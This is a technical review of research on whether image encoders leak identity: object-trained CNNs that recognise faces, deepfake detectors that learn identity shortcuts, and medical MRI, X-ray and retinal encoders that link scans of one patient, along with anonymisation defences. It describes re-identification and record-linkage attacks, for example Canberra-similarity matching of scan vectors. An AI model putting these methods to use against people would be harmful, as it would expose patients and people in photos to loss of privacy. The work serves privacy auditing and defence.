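Most encoders that engineers reuse are much larger and trained on objects. In *Face processing emerges from object-trained convolutional neural networks*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested five of them (three from the VGG family, ResNet101 and DenseNet169). They froze all but the final layer of each ImageNet-trained network and trained a new final layer to name 1,000 people from the VGGFace2 photo collection. Accuracy on validation photos averaged 34%, ranging from 26% for VGG16 to 45% for DenseNet169, compared with 0.1% for guessing.

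These networks were almost certainly trained on images with visible human faces. Zhao and colleagues say the networks had no experience of faces because the curators of ImageNet had blurred them. But the blurred version dates from 2021, and they used the standard weights supplied with PyTorch, a common software library, which come from training on the original photos.

Many ImageNet photos include people. For *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet* (2021), Yang, Yau and colleagues ran a face detector over all 1,431,093 images and paid crowdworkers to correct its output. They found 562,626 faces in 243,198 images, or 17% of the total. Only three of the 1,000 categories are kinds of people (scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player), but people also appear in photos of clothes, musical instruments and beer bottles. In 106 categories, more than half of the images contain a face. A network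 trained on ImageNet has therefore processed hundreds of thousands of faces, even though its training labels didn't include anyone's identity.

Zhao and colleagues' second set of networks provides better evidence. They trained the same five architectures on Caltech-256, a smaller collection of object photos, after research assistants had removed 12 human-related categories, along with stray people in other pictures. These networks averaged 20% accuracy on the same 1,000 identities, still 200 times better than guessing. Also removing all the animals, in case their faces had substituted for human ones, made no clear difference.

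Caltech-256 is smaller and less varied than ImageNet, and Zhao and colleagues attribute the fall from 34% to 20% to that difference. The fall therefore may not show how much the faces in ImageNet contributed. DenseNet169's results support their explanation. It was the best of the five networks after training on ImageNet and the worst after training on Caltech-256, at 7%, which looks more like the effect of too little data for a large network than of a lack of people in the training images.

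### Taking the faces out of ImageNet

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network*, came closer to changing only the faces. They screened ImageNet with a face detector and two human raters, and deleted every image that contained a human or primate face, including cartoons and artworks. They then dropped categories with too few remaining images. This left 662,619 training images, about half the original number, in 736 categories. They trained AlexNet on these images and compared it with the standard version.

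To test for identity, the researchers froze the convolutional layers and trained a new classifier to name 133 people, with 250 photos of each. Guessing would be right 0.75% of the time. The classifier was right 69.3% of the time with the network that had never processed a face and 65.9% with the standard network. With ResNet-18, a deeper CNN, the figures were 65.3% and 59.8%, respectively.

So a network's features can reveal identity even if its training data contained no faces. Xu and colleagues even think that leaving faces out makes identification easier. In the standard AlexNet, which was trained with faces, the vectors of different faces were more similar to one another and more distinct from those of objects than in the network trained without them. This made it easier to recognize something as a face (93.9% against 86.5%) but may have made it harder to tell whose face it was. Kornblith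 and colleagues had seen something similar when losses that grouped each category more tightly erased the differences within it.

I would be cautious about

 the size of that advantage, since the identity test compared only one network of each kind, and two training runs on the same data can also differ by a few points. The classifier was also far more powerful than a linear probe. Its first layer connects 43,264 inputs to 4,096 outputs, which makes about 177 million weights, enough to learn a good deal about faces by itself. Without an untrained network for comparison, the 69.3% can't be credited entirely to what AlexNet had learned from objects.

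Blurring the faces in such an encoder's training photos therefore protects the people in those photos, but probably not the people whose pictures a company later runs through the encoder.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Khosla and Wehbe (2026) made the most recent measurement in *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity*. They trained CNNs from scratch, each to predict one brain region's fMRI responses in people looking at photos of everyday scenes. They then trained linear classifiers (probes) to name 20 celebrities from the networks' predicted responses, using 100 training photos of each celebrity.

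With 20 people to choose from, the network for the fusiform face area, a region that responds strongly to faces, reached 85% accuracy, compared with 5% for guessing. The networks for regions associated with words, bodies and places reached 79 to 80%, and an ordinary ImageNet classifier reached 78%. Apart from the face area network, very different kinds of training led to almost the same result, as the mundane explanation predicts. A network trained specifically for face recognition did better than all of them. These percentages are much easier to reach than Zhao and colleagues' 34%, which was among 1,000 people.

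Object-trained networks also seem to process faces differently from networks trained to recognise people. Gupta and Dobs (2025), in *Human-like face pareidolia emerges in deep neural networks*, cite earlier work in which several hallmarks of human face perception, including particular trouble with upside-down faces, appeared only in CNNs trained to identify individuals. Zhao and colleagues found that their object-trained networks were 5 to 8 points worse with upside-down faces, but those networks had to decide whether a picture showed a face, and their final layer had been trained on faces. In Xu and colleagues' AlexNet, which was trained without faces, the units most selective for faces responded about equally to upright and upside-down faces.

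An attacker can use features that don't work the way human perception does, but specialised training matters for matching photos of strangers. In *Experience Alone Can Generate Human Face Specialization*, Guy, Rosemblaum and Yovel (2026) trained 1,224 networks to recognise varying numbers of White adults, then tested whether they could match photos of people outside the training set. Performance on upright White faces rose steeply with the number of training photos, while performance on upside-down faces improved little. Their study included no object-trained networks, and Zhao, Xu and Khosla and their colleagues all ran closed-set tests, so none of these studies measured how well object-trained features match two photos of a stranger. Such features would probably do worse at this than on closed-set tests.

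## Deepfake detectors that learn whose face they see

A deepfake detector is a network trained to sort pictures of faces into real and fake. Like an expression classifier, it has no obvious need to know who is in the picture. In *Implicit Identity Leakage*, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2022) argue that detectors learn identity anyway and that this makes them worse at their task. They use this to explain a familiar failure, in which a detector is almost perfect on videos from its training collection but close to guessing on videos from elsewhere. If they are right, identity leakage harms the detector's owner as well as the people in the pictures.

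### How identity could become a shortcut

When software puts Ana's face into a video of Ben, it loses some of her features while fitting them to his head, so the resulting face doesn't fully match either person. Dong and colleagues illustrate this by swapping such a fake face back onto the person it came from, who then looks different.

A training set of real and fake videos contains the faces of actual people and blended faces. A network can lower its loss by learning which faces are which, without learning to detect traces of editing. Facial identity is then a shortcut, a clue that predicts the label in the training data but not in general. On a new dataset with new faces, the network could label a real video as fake because of the person's appearance.

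Dong and colleagues trained their detectors on FaceForensics++ (FF++), using 720 YouTube videos and 3,600 fakes made from them with five methods. Three methods swap faces. The other two, Face2Face and NeuralTextures, change a person's expression or mouth movements and are meant to preserve identity, so the explanation fits them less well.

### Probing five detectors

Dong and colleagues tested deepfake detectors built on five CNNs, ResNet-18, ResNet-34, ResNet-50, Xception and EfficientNet-b3. They froze each detector and trained a linear probe to identify people from its last-layer features. They did this on FF++ and on two datasets the detectors had not been trained on, Celeb-DF (celebrity videos and face swaps made from them) and LFW (a standard face-recognition collection). The probes identified people with varying success and did best on powerful networks such as EfficientNet-b3.

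Dong and colleagues published the accuracies only as curves, so it is hard to compare this leak with the one in the FaceScrub gender classifier. They also don't compare the detectors with the networks they started from. In their main experiments, those networks were already trained on ImageNet, and Zhao and colleagues found that the features of such networks reveal identity even without further training. Some of the identity information was therefore probably there before deepfake training began. The probes show that detectors leak identity, but not that learning to detect deepfakes causes the leak.

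### The interaction score

A detector might contain information about identity without using it. Dong and colleagues reasoned that identity lies in the combination of eyes, nose and mouth rather than in any single part of the face. To measure how much identity influences a detector's output, they tried to separate the effect of the combination from the effects of the parts.

They divided each picture into a 16-by-16 grid and used Shapley values, a concept from game theory that divides a joint result among the players who produced it. Here the players are the squares of the grid and the result is the detector's score f. The interaction of a group of squares is the Shapley value of the group, treated as one player, minus the values its members would have individually. When the group is the whole picture N, this reduces to

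I(N) = [f(N) − f(∅)] − Σᵢ [f({i}) − f(∅)],

where f(∅) is the score for a blank baseline picture and f({i}) the score when only square i is visible. With just two squares, suppose the blank picture scores 0.1, the eyes alone 0.2, the mouth alone 0.3 and both together 0.9. The whole adds 0.8 to the baseline and the parts add 0.1 and 0.2, which leaves an interaction of 0.5.

Dong and colleagues then used I(N) alone to sort real frames from fake ones. They report the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen fake frame scores higher than a randomly chosen real one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 50%.

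| AUC of the interaction score | ResNet-18 | ResNet-34 | ResNet-50 | Xception | EfficientNet-b3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FF++ (same dataset) | 81.53% | 89.77% | 99.58% | 97.32% | 94.87% |
| Celeb-DF (new dataset) | 46.88% | 47.22% | 49.47% | 47.23% | 44.43% |

They conclude that identity helps on the familiar dataset and misleads the detector on the new one. The second claim is stronger than the figures allow. Celeb-DF has 178 real and 340 fake test videos, according to *Deepfake Detection that Generalizes Across Benchmarks* (Yermakov, Cech and colleagues, 2025). If each video counts as one observation, the standard error of an AUC near 50% is about 2.7 points. Using several frames per video reduces this error somewhat, but only EfficientNet-b3 is clearly below chance. The five results also aren't independent, since all the detectors used the same training and test videos. A safer conclusion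 is that the interaction score became useless on Celeb-DF.

The detectors' ordinary scores were a little better on Celeb-DF. The supplement to *Implicit Identity Leakage* (2023) lists frame-level AUCs between 57% and 62% on that dataset for the same five architectures, trained without data augmentation. This fits the view that whatever carried over to the new dataset came from individual squares.

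### Does the score isolate identity?

Many things depend on the whole face, and identity may well be one of them. The detectors take pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, so each square is 14 pixels wide, and anything that takes more than one square to recognise counts as interaction. That includes legitimate signs of a fake, such as a seam around a pasted face, a mismatch in skin tone between cheek and neck, or lighting that comes from two directions. These signs might also differ between FF++ and Celeb-DF, whose fakes all come from a single algorithm, and such a difference would produce the same pattern in the table.

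The interaction score can also be low for reasons unrelated to identity. Suppose the eyes and the mouth both show an obvious editing artefact, and each alone raises the detector's output f from 0.1 to 0.8, while both together raise it to 0.9. The interaction is the joint rise minus the two separate rises, or 0.8 − (0.7 + 0.7) = −0.6. A picture with plenty of local evidence that it is fake would then get a lower interaction score than a real one. How often this happens depends on how f is scaled, but an AUC below 50% doesn't have to come from misleading faces.

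The high scores on FF++ are another difficulty for the identity explanation. The 140 original videos in the FF++ test set are not among the 720 training videos, so most of the people in them are presumably new too. Memorising which training faces were real would therefore help a detector little on the test set. To reach 99.58%, the combination of squares must contain something that applies to unfamiliar people, such as a general difference between natural and blended faces or an artefact common to these five methods, neither of which is quite the same as knowing whose face it is.

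### Looking for local artefacts instead

Dong and colleagues' remedy is to make the detector concentrate on small areas, which reveal less about identity. Their artefact detection module borrows from object detection. It adds four layers to the end of the network, with grids of 7 by 7, 5 by 5, 3 by 3 and 1 by 1. At each position in the first three grids, the module considers several boxes of different sizes, predicts whether each contains an artefact, and adjusts the box to fit it. The last layer feeds into the final decision about the whole picture. The training loss is

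L = L_cls + β · L_det,

where L_cls penalises wrong answers about the picture, L_det penalises wrong answers about the boxes, and β is 0.1.

Public datasets don't mark where the artefacts are, so Dong and colleagues made new training pictures using what they call multi-scale facial swap. They take a fake frame and its original, find the window where the two differ most, and paste that window from the fake into the original, so they know exactly where the artefact is. The new fake shows almost the same person as the real picture, so identity is little help in telling them apart. Sometimes they swap the whole face instead.

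For ResNet-34, they report the effect of adding these parts to ordinary data augmentation (random cropping, blur, noise and JPEG compression). DFDC is a harder test set, with 2,500 real and 2,500 fake videos. The figures are AUCs for whole videos:

| Trained on FF++ with | FF++ | Celeb-DF | DFDC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing added | 99.88% | 64.05% | 48.73% |
| Augmentation | 99.74% | 80.07% | 62.46% |
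| Augmentation and facial swap | 99.75% | 86.68% | 67.94% |
| Augmentation, facial swap and artefact module | 99.70% | 91.15% | 71.49% |

Augmentation provides 16 of the 27 points gained on Celeb-DF. Dong and colleagues suggest that it disrupts identity "to some degree". This is possible, but slight blurring or compression leaves people recognisable and may remove faint traces of editing. Augmentation may instead stop the detector from relying on traces peculiar to FF++. The artefact module, added last, contributes 4.5 points on Celeb-DF and 3.6 on DFDC.

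Another of their experiments fits the identity explanation poorly. They trained Xception on the fakes of one method at a time and tested it on four. If the remedy works by removing identity as a clue, it should help most after training on face swaps. It raised average performance by only 1.5 points after training on Deepfakes and 4.4 after FaceSwap, but by 10.9 after Face2Face and 12.6 after NeuralTextures, the two methods that are supposed to preserve identity. These two methods may alter identity slightly, but it's hard to see why they would alter it more than a swap does.

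The module also improved a detector trained on self-blended images. Each fake in the training data is a real photo blended with an altered copy of itself, so real and fake show the same person. The detector's AUC on DFDC still rose from 72.4% to 79.6%. Looking for local artefacts evidently helps, and a good part of the benefit seems to have little to do with identity.

The remedy reduced the leak. With ResNet-34, a linear probe identified people less accurately from the new model's features than from the plain detector's. In the supplement, Dong and colleagues also reduced the features to two dimensions and drew a rectangle around each person's pictures. The rectangles overlapped more in the new model, but this is weak evidence because people who overlap in two dimensions may be easy to separate in the full vector. The probes still found some identity information, so the remedy does not guarantee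 privacy.

### Later tests of the diagnosis

Yermakov and colleagues tested the effect of the training data more directly. They drew 20 training sets from FF++ in which every fake had its original among the real videos, and 20 in which no fake did. The sets were equal in size and had the same real videos. Detectors trained on the unmatched sets overfitted faster and did worse on validation videos from other datasets. When a real video and its fake differ only in the editing, the network has little else to learn from. Newer detectors such as *TwinD* (2026) also train on matched pairs for this reason. But matching removes differences in background as well as in faces, so the experiment supports the idea that detectors learn shortcuts without showing that identity is one of them.

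In *FairTalking-Bench*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made fake videos with eight generators that animate a portrait to match a speech recording. They trained four detectors on real and fake videos, with different people in the fakes than in the real videos. One detector, Xception, reached an AUC of 99.98% on the standard test, but only 46.24% when each fake showed the same person as a real video. The other three scored between 42% and 55% in that case, where guessing would give 50%. Wu and colleagues then changed only the portraits, keeping the real videos, speech and generators the same. All four detectors scored at least 97.97% when the portraits showed other people, but were again close to guessing when they showed the same people as the real videos.

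Wu and colleagues call identity shortcuts "a plausible explanation", but their comparison allows another. The portraits of other people came from FFHQ, a collection of high-quality photographs, while the matching portraits were frames from the real videos. The detectors had been trained on fakes made from FFHQ photos, so they may have learned to recognise videos made from such photos. No person appeared in both the training and the standard test videos, so simply memorising faces cannot explain the standard test results either. In the matched test, training the detectors on videos of the same people also made little difference.

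As further evidence, Wu and colleagues plot ArcFace vectors of the standard test videos, and the real and fake faces form separate groups. But Li, Smith and Huber found that ArcFace vectors also contain information about pose and expression, so something other than identity may separate the groups. Using FFHQ portraits for both the matched and unmatched fakes would settle this, but would require real videos of the people in FFHQ.

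Kim, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *SELFI*, tested how well identity alone can expose a fake. They trained a small classifier on vectors from a frozen face-recognition model that had never been trained on deepfakes, using one FF++ method at a time. The classifier trained on Deepfakes had an AUC of 84.6% when tested on the same method and 74.5% on a different one. The classifier trained on Face2Face had an AUC of 82.6% on Face2Face but only 52.3% on Deepfakes. The classifier trained on NeuralTextures reached only 60.8% even on NeuralTextures.

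The Face2Face result fits Dong and colleagues' account well, because the clue works in training and fails elsewhere. But Face2Face changes expressions and leaves the person the same, so the classifier may have used other information in the vectors. Kim and colleagues conclude that identity is sometimes useful and shouldn't simply be suppressed. For each picture, their detector computes how much weight to give the face-recognition vector. They report an average gain of 3.1 points over earlier methods on four new datasets.

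Detectors can also learn shortcuts other than identity from FF++. *When Stillness Looks Fake* (2026) found that nearly all the leading detectors it tested give real videos of the same person higher fake scores when the mouth moves less. It traces this bias to FF++, where fakes tend to have less mouth movement. Identity can't explain the bias, because the person is the same in the videos being compared.

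### Better detection can leave the leak in place

A detector can stop using identity in its decisions while its features still encode it, like the classifier in the glasses example. Training on matched pairs removes the reward for using identity, but it doesn't penalise the encoder for keeping that information.

Some recent designs add identity information on purpose. Kim and colleagues' detector runs a face-recognition model on every picture. *MARE* (2026) separates identity from traces of forgery by training one part of its features to identify the person. The forgery features may then contain less identity information, but the system still contains a face recogniser. Anyone who stores all its features therefore also stores biometric vectors.

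Collins, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Paired Geometric Supervision for Generalizable Deepfake Detection*, offer a subtler case. Their encoder is a transformer, and they scale its vectors to length 1. For a real frame with vector z_r and its fake with vector z_f, they define the direction of manipulation as

v = (z_f − z_r) / ‖z_f − z_r‖.

The vectors for the real and fake frames differ only along the direction v. The rest of each vector is the same and contains what the frames have in common, such as the background and, if the fake preserves it, the person's identity. Training pushes the two vectors apart along v. The best version of the method averaged an AUC of 92.82% over 17 datasets, compared with 91.58% for the strongest earlier detector tested.

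That version also has two loss terms for the remainders. One pushes the remainders in a batch apart, and the other pulls together those from frames of the same video. This is similar to how a face-recognition model is trained, with videos in place of people. The encoder might satisfy both terms by recognising the background or the lighting, but the face distinguishes videos equally well. A detector trained this way could generalise better than Dong and colleagues' plain classifiers and still make the people in its videos easier to identify.

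## Medical image encoders that link scans of one patient

Hospitals often scan the same person several times, and the scans can end up in different places, such as a clinic's archive and a public research collection. A hospital that releases feature vectors instead of scans may hope that nobody can use them to link these records. Bajar and colleagues tested whether feature vectors can link brain MRI scans of the same patient, using frozen encoders not trained to recognise patients.

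### Five encoders and two sets of brain scans

Three of the five encoders are ResNets trained on brain MRI. Two of these, 3D-Neuro-SimCLR and Brain-MRI-SSL, were trained with contrastive learning, the label-free method that He and Zhang used on faces. The third, AnatCL, was trained to give similar vectors to people of similar age and brain anatomy. The other two encoders are transformers from outside brain imaging. DINO-ViT was trained on ordinary photographs without labels, and SAM-Med3D was trained to outline organs in many kinds of medical scan.

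Both test collections include Alzheimer's patients and healthy people, and none of the encoders had trained on either collection. OASIS-2 has 150 people with two to five visits each, at least a year apart. MIRIAD has 69 people with up to nine visits each, some two weeks apart. At some visits, the MIRIAD team scanned people twice in a row. Bajar and colleagues dropped 185 of these repeats, which left 523 scans.

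The experiment treats each scan in turn as the leaked one and compares its vector with those of all the other scans in the collection. The attack succeeds if the most similar scan belongs to the same person. The attacker trains no probe, and the collection always contains another scan of that person.

### Canberra similarity and the linkability score

To compare two vectors a and b, Bajar and colleagues used a similarity based on the Canberra distance:

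s(a, b) = 1 / (1 + Σₖ |aₖ − bₖ| / (|aₖ| + |bₖ|)).

The Canberra distance measures each difference relative to the size of the numbers involved, so a few large numbers can't outweigh many small ones. Suppose the leaked vector is (10, 1), scan A has the vector (12, 1.1) and scan B has (10, 2). By plain distance, B is closer (1.0 compared with 2.0). The Canberra sum for A is 2/22 + 0.1/2.1 ≈ 0.14, which gives a similarity of 0.88. For B it is 0 + 1/3, which gives 0.75, so the attacker picks A.

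This only partly fixes the problem in the glasses example. Ana's photo with glasses has a Canberra similarity of 0.476 to her other photo and 0.481 to Ben's photo with glasses, so the attacker would still choose Ben. A trained probe might therefore link more scans than this fixed rule does.

Rank-1 accuracy depends on the gallery, so the researchers also calculated a linkability score from pairs of scans. For each similarity value t, it compares the probability that a pair with that value comes from one person (H) with the probability that it comes from two (H̄):

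D = ∫ p(t | H) · max(0, P(H | t) − P(H̄ | t)) dt.

The score is 0 if similarity never makes "same person" the likelier answer, and 1 if it separates the two kinds of pair perfectly. In a simple case, similarity takes only three values, and same-person and different-person pairs are equally common:

| Similarity | Same-person pairs | Different-person pairs | P(H given t) | Contribution to D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
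| High | 60% | 0% | 1.00 | 0.60 × (1.00 − 0.00) = 0.60 |
| Medium | 30% | 10% | 0.75 | 0.30 × (0.75 − 0.25) = 0.15 |
| Low | 10% | 90% | 0.10 | 0 |

The total is 0.75, but it depends on how common same-person pairs are. If there were 100 different-person pairs for every same-person pair, a medium similarity would nearly always be a false alarm, and D would fall to 0.60. A hospital that knows which of its scans belong together can calculate the score before it releases anything, and the researchers recommend doing so as an audit.

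### Which encoders leak most

| | OASIS-2 rank-1 | OASIS-2 linkability | MIRIAD rank-1 | MIRIAD linkability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AnatCL | 92.1% | 0.93 | 99.4% | 0.97 |
| DINO-ViT | 82.4% | 0.78 | 97.5% | 0.88 |
| 3D-Neuro-SimCLR | 66.5% | 0.66 | 97.1% | 0.79 |
| Brain-MRI-SSL | 57.6% | 0.56 | 97.3% | 0.85 |
| SAM-Med3D | 13.9% | 0.26 | 77.5% | 0.51 |
| 15 brain measurements | 75.0% | 0.81 | 99.9% | 0.98 |
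| Guessing | 0.7% | – | 1.5% | – |

(For SAM-Med3D on MIRIAD, the text of the paper gives 89%, which conflicts with the 77.5% in its tables.)

AnatCL's result is the easiest to explain, because it was trained to represent anatomy, and anatomy distinguishes one brain from another. The anatomical descriptors that guided its training link patients almost as well on their own as the full vectors do. Its input is a map of grey matter, which doesn't include the face, so the match can't come from facial features. Removing the face is a common way to anonymise a scan, but in an earlier study by some of the same researchers, brain measurements still re-identified 66 to 73% of people after defacing.

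Contrastive training doesn't explain the ranking, although it also seems close to training on identity. Most scans in a large collection come from different people, so an encoder that learns to tell scans apart will mostly be telling people apart. But DINO-ViT, which was trained on photographs rather than scans and without contrasting different images, linked more patients on OASIS-2 than either contrastive brain encoder. Similarly, the scene classifier revealed more about faces than an expression classifier did.

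SAM-Med3D leaks the least identity information, and Bajar and colleagues suggest that its training task may be the reason. To outline an organ, a network has to decide correctly which points lie inside it, whoever the patient is. This training does not reward the network for summarising a scan in a way that distinguishes that scan from others.

Preprocessing is another possible reason. AnatCL's pipeline warps every brain to fit a common template, while 3D-Neuro-SimCLR's removes the skull from the images and uses a simpler alignment. SAM-Med3D has no brain-specific preprocessing, so its vectors may change with the position of the patient's head in the scanner. On OASIS-2, the leak in these three encoders increases with the amount of preprocessing. The encoders also differ in architecture and training data, so the study can't isolate the effect of segmentation.

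SAM-Med3D's vectors have a low linkage rate, but they still reveal other information about the patient. A probe for the patient's sex had a balanced accuracy of 86.3% on its OASIS-2 vectors, the second-best result of the five encoders, compared with 50% for guessing. The probe on AnatCL's vectors, which link patients best, reached only 67.7%.

### Chest X-ray networks trained to match patients

Much higher figures exist for chest X-rays, but they come from a network trained specifically to tell whether two images show the same patient. Packhäuser, Gündel and colleagues (2022), in *Deep learning-based patient re-identification is able to exploit the biometric nature...*, trained it on pairs of X-rays labelled as showing the same patient or different patients. The pairs came from ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 images from 30,805 people. On patients outside the training set, the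 network reached an AUC of 0.9940, meaning that a same-patient pair scored higher than a different-patient pair 99.4% of the time.

One version of the network recognised 97% of same-patient pairs taken less than a year apart and still recognised 86% of those taken twelve years apart. Without further training, the network reached an AUC of 0.9870 on CheXpert, another X-ray collection. Heat maps of the pixels that influenced the network highlighted the ribs and the outline of the lungs.

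This shows that a chest X-ray contains enough information for a network trained for the task to identify a patient. We can infer little from this about a reused encoder, which has had no such training. The training also took a lot of data. With 100,000 training pairs instead of 800,000, the AUC was only 0.8610. Even the best network had an FMR of 1.8% at its chosen threshold, which would produce more than 500 false matches in a search through 30,000 strangers.

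Liang, Ni and Balakrishnan (2023), in *X-ray Recognition*, trained one DenseNet-121 to match patients in CheXpert and another to predict characteristics such as age, sex and race, then used the features of both for matching. The first reached an AUC of 0.99, while the second was much less accurate, including on pairs of the same sex. A chest X-ray encoder trained for another purpose may therefore discard much of the identity information in the image, or at least make it harder to recover.

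### The dispute over near-identical images

Nebbia, Kumar and colleagues (2025) studied reused encoders earlier in *Re-identification of patients from imaging features extracted by foundation models*. Foundation models are large networks trained on broad data for many later uses. According to Bajar and colleagues, the study found that features from frozen medical encoders could retrieve images of the same patient among retinal photographs, chest X-rays and OCT scans (cross-sections of the retina made with light).

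*Robust retinal identity matching for patient identity verification and retrieval* (Vargas Quiros, Bontempi and colleagues, 2026) reports a rank-1 accuracy of 82.3% on retinal photographs. The encoder was fine-tuned for retrieval, so this result doesn't measure what a frozen encoder leaks. The test involved only about 180 patients, and the dataset had an average of almost 22 images per patient.

In their reply, *Near-identical images, not foundation models, explain purported re-identification*, Engelmann, Wagner and colleagues (2026) attributed the result to near-duplicates in the test set. If a photographer takes several pictures of an eye in one sitting, the nearest match to one picture may be another from the same minute, which an attacker could find by comparing pixels. Such a match is also of little use, because the attacker would already need an image from the same appointment.

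An encoder can identify people across appointments from the retina itself. Vargas Quiros and colleagues trained one to recognise individual eyes from 227,004 photographs, then removed near-duplicates, meaning pictures of the same part of the retina from the same visit and camera. Rank-1 accuracy stayed at 99.7% in a gallery of about 4,400 eyes from the Rotterdam Study, a long-running population study, and fell from 98.3% to 97.6% in an American collection of about 8,500 eyes. But this encoder, like the chest X-ray network, was trained on identity labels.

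In *Revealing Eye-dentity*, the most relevant retinal test of frozen encoders, Seibel, Brügge and colleagues (2026) trained a small classifier to decide whether two sets of OCT features came from the same person. With features from RETFound, an encoder specialised in retinal images, the classifier reached a rank-1 accuracy of 78% on high-resolution scans, and general-purpose encoders did only slightly worse. Performance was close to chance when the two scans came from different devices. The features evidently contain information about the person, but it seems to be mixed with information about the device.

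### How far the MRI study answers the objection

Bajar and colleagues excluded the most obvious duplicates by removing the back-to-back scans. MIRIAD also rules out the possibility that an encoder links a patient's scans by recognising the hospital's scanner, which could happen if no two patients went to the same hospital. Frozen encoders are well suited to recognising scanners. *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (2026) reports that probes on eleven frozen encoders of blood-cell images identified which of four scanners had made an image 99.7% of the time on average, and the type of cell 89.1% of the time.

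Malone, Cash and colleagues (2013) report in *MIRIAD* that one radiographer made all the scans on the same scanner with the same settings, so the scanner can't be used to identify a patient. However, this also makes linking easier, because a patient's scans don't vary with the equipment. The attack that worries Bajar and colleagues involves two clinics, which will often have different scanners, and Seibel and colleagues' retinal matching failed when the scanners differed. Similarly, in *Learning Robust Visual Features in Computed Tomography Enables Efficient Transfer Learning* (2026), a study of CT encoders, the most similar vectors could come from scans with the same scanner settings rather than the same clinical findings.

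MIRIAD's short intervals between visits are another weakness. Malone and colleagues cite an average loss of 2.23% of brain volume per year, or about 0.1% over the average 16 days between the first two visits, so scans from those visits show almost the same brain. An attack on one visit succeeds if any of the patient's other visits ranks first, and a scan from a nearby date is often available to match.

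The number of visits matters less. When the researchers randomly cut MIRIAD to between two and five scans per person, AnatCL still linked 99.0% and DINO-ViT 96.2%, although SAM-Med3D fell from 77.5% to 59.1%.

The OASIS-2 results are a better answer to Engelmann and colleagues' objection because the scans are at least a year apart. AnatCL's 92.1% and DINO-ViT's 82.4% therefore can't come from repeated scans in one session. The results don't show whether these encoders can link a patient's scans from different hospitals, because all 150 people come from one research cohort, according to *The Knight Alzheimer Research Imaging (KARI) dataset*.

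We also can't tell from a gallery of 150 people how well the attack would work in a large hospital. If every stranger had the same small, independent chance of looking more similar to the leaked scan than the right patient does, AnatCL's 92.1% accuracy among 150 people would fall to about 0.921⁶⁷, or 0.4%, among 10,000. If instead all the failures came from a few poor scans that no method could match, accuracy would stay near 92%. The true figure is probably somewhere in between.

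When the signal is weak, matching accuracy can fall steeply as the number of candidates grows. *An expert consensus on identification likelihood in NeuroImaging data* (Pernet, Arvaneh and colleagues, 2026) cites simulations of matching defaced MRI scans to photographs from *Demystifying the likelihood of reidentification in neuroimaging data* (Jwa and colleagues, 2024). Accuracy was 9.6% with 157 candidates, 0.8% with 6,500 and 0.03% with 865,000. Those attacks relied on what remained of the face, so the figures don't carry over to brain features, but they are a reason not to apply a rate from a small gallery to a whole population.

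The MRI results also give some support to the second half of Engelmann and colleagues' title, that foundation models aren't responsible. The last attack in the table used no encoder, only 15 anatomical measurements from FreeSurfer, a standard program for analysing brain scans. It beat every encoder on MIRIAD and three of the five on OASIS-2. Brains are distinctive enough that a short list of measurements identifies them, and the encoders may simply preserve those differences. Without results for an untrained network or the raw scans, we can't tell how much training added. A hospital that releases the vectors risks the same leak whatever its cause.

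Whether linking scans reveals a patient's name depends on what other data the attacker has. Neuroimaging researchers Pernet and colleagues rated types of brain data from 1 to 5 for two risks. For grey-matter maps, the kind of input AnatCL uses, they rated the likelihood of singling someone out at 4 and of re-identifying them at 2. They rated re-identification lower because few databases connect brain scans to named people and are open to outsiders. This makes an attack by a stranger unlikely, but it offers less protection against someone with access to another clinic's records. Linkage matters even without a name, and European regulators include it among their criteria for anonymity.

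### Anonymising the images first

One way to reduce identity leakage is to alter the images before anyone computes features from them. *LAPIS* (Paul, Shovo and Sidibé, 2026) does this for chest X-rays. Its encoder compresses each image into a 32 by 32 grid with 128 numbers at each position, and its decoder rebuilds the image.

Training concentrates identity in 8 directions of the 128-dimensional space, leaving the rest for medical content. One loss term pulls together different X-rays of the same patient within those 8 directions. A second network is trained to match patients using the remaining directions, while the encoder is trained to make that matching fail. Other loss terms preserve signs of disease. Before an X-ray is released, LAPIS replaces its identity part with a blend from two other patients, and the decoder produces a new X-ray. The decoder is trained on such swaps because otherwise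 it can't produce a convincing X-ray from the mismatched parts.

Paul and colleagues then trained attackers on the anonymised images, so that the altered style alone wouldn't fool them. They tested whether an attacker could match a released image to another X-ray of the same patient and to its own original. They also trained a network to diagnose diseases from the released images and tested it on real ones:

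| Released images | AUC, matching another X-ray | AUC, matching the original | AUC, diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 0.974 | 0.999 | 0.812 |
| Rebuilt, identity unchanged | 0.961 | 0.983 | 0.798 |
| PriCheXy-Net | 0.826 | 0.784 | 0.768 |
| LAPIS | 0.791 | 0.868 | 0.786 |

LAPIS makes linking much harder, but linking still reaches an AUC of 0.791, far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Paul and colleagues report that diagnostic performance fell by 0.012 compared with the rebuilt images. Compared with the original images, which a hospital would otherwise release, it fell by 0.026. The loss was largest for hernia and emphysema. It was 0.034 for emphysema, and the hernia estimate is unreliable because it comes from only 28 patients.

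PriCheXy-Net, an earlier method, warps the shape of the image instead. It is better than LAPIS at hiding which original a released image came from, probably because LAPIS leaves most of the anatomy's geometry in place. The PriCheXy-Net paper reported an AUC of 0.577, much lower than the 0.826 that Paul and colleagues measured. They attribute the gap to a difference in task, because the earlier test matched images to their originals. But they measured 0.784 on that task too, so retraining the attackers probably explains part of the gap. An anonymisation method can look much safer than it is if the attacker used to test it was never trained on its output.

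They also repeated the matching test using only different-patient pairs with similar acquisition details. The AUC fell from 0.961 to 0.921 for the rebuilt images and from 0.791 to 0.742 for LAPIS. Some of the ability to recognise patients in chest X-rays therefore comes from how the images were made, as critics of the retinal study suspected, but most of it remains without that clue.

LAPIS releases altered pictures rather than vectors. A hospital could run a public encoder on these pictures and share the resulting vectors, which couldn't contain more information about the patient than the pictures do. Paul and colleagues didn't test this, and it would help only if the vectors remained useful for diagnosis after both the alteration and the encoding.

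## General-purpose image encoders used as face matchers

Companies that search large photo collections usually use general-purpose encoders, which are networks trained on millions or billions of web pictures and used for many tasks. The experiments on object classifiers did not settle whether such encoders can match two photos of a stranger. Three newer studies test this, and their figures for encoders trained on captions range from 16% to 97%.

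### Three results that seem to conflict

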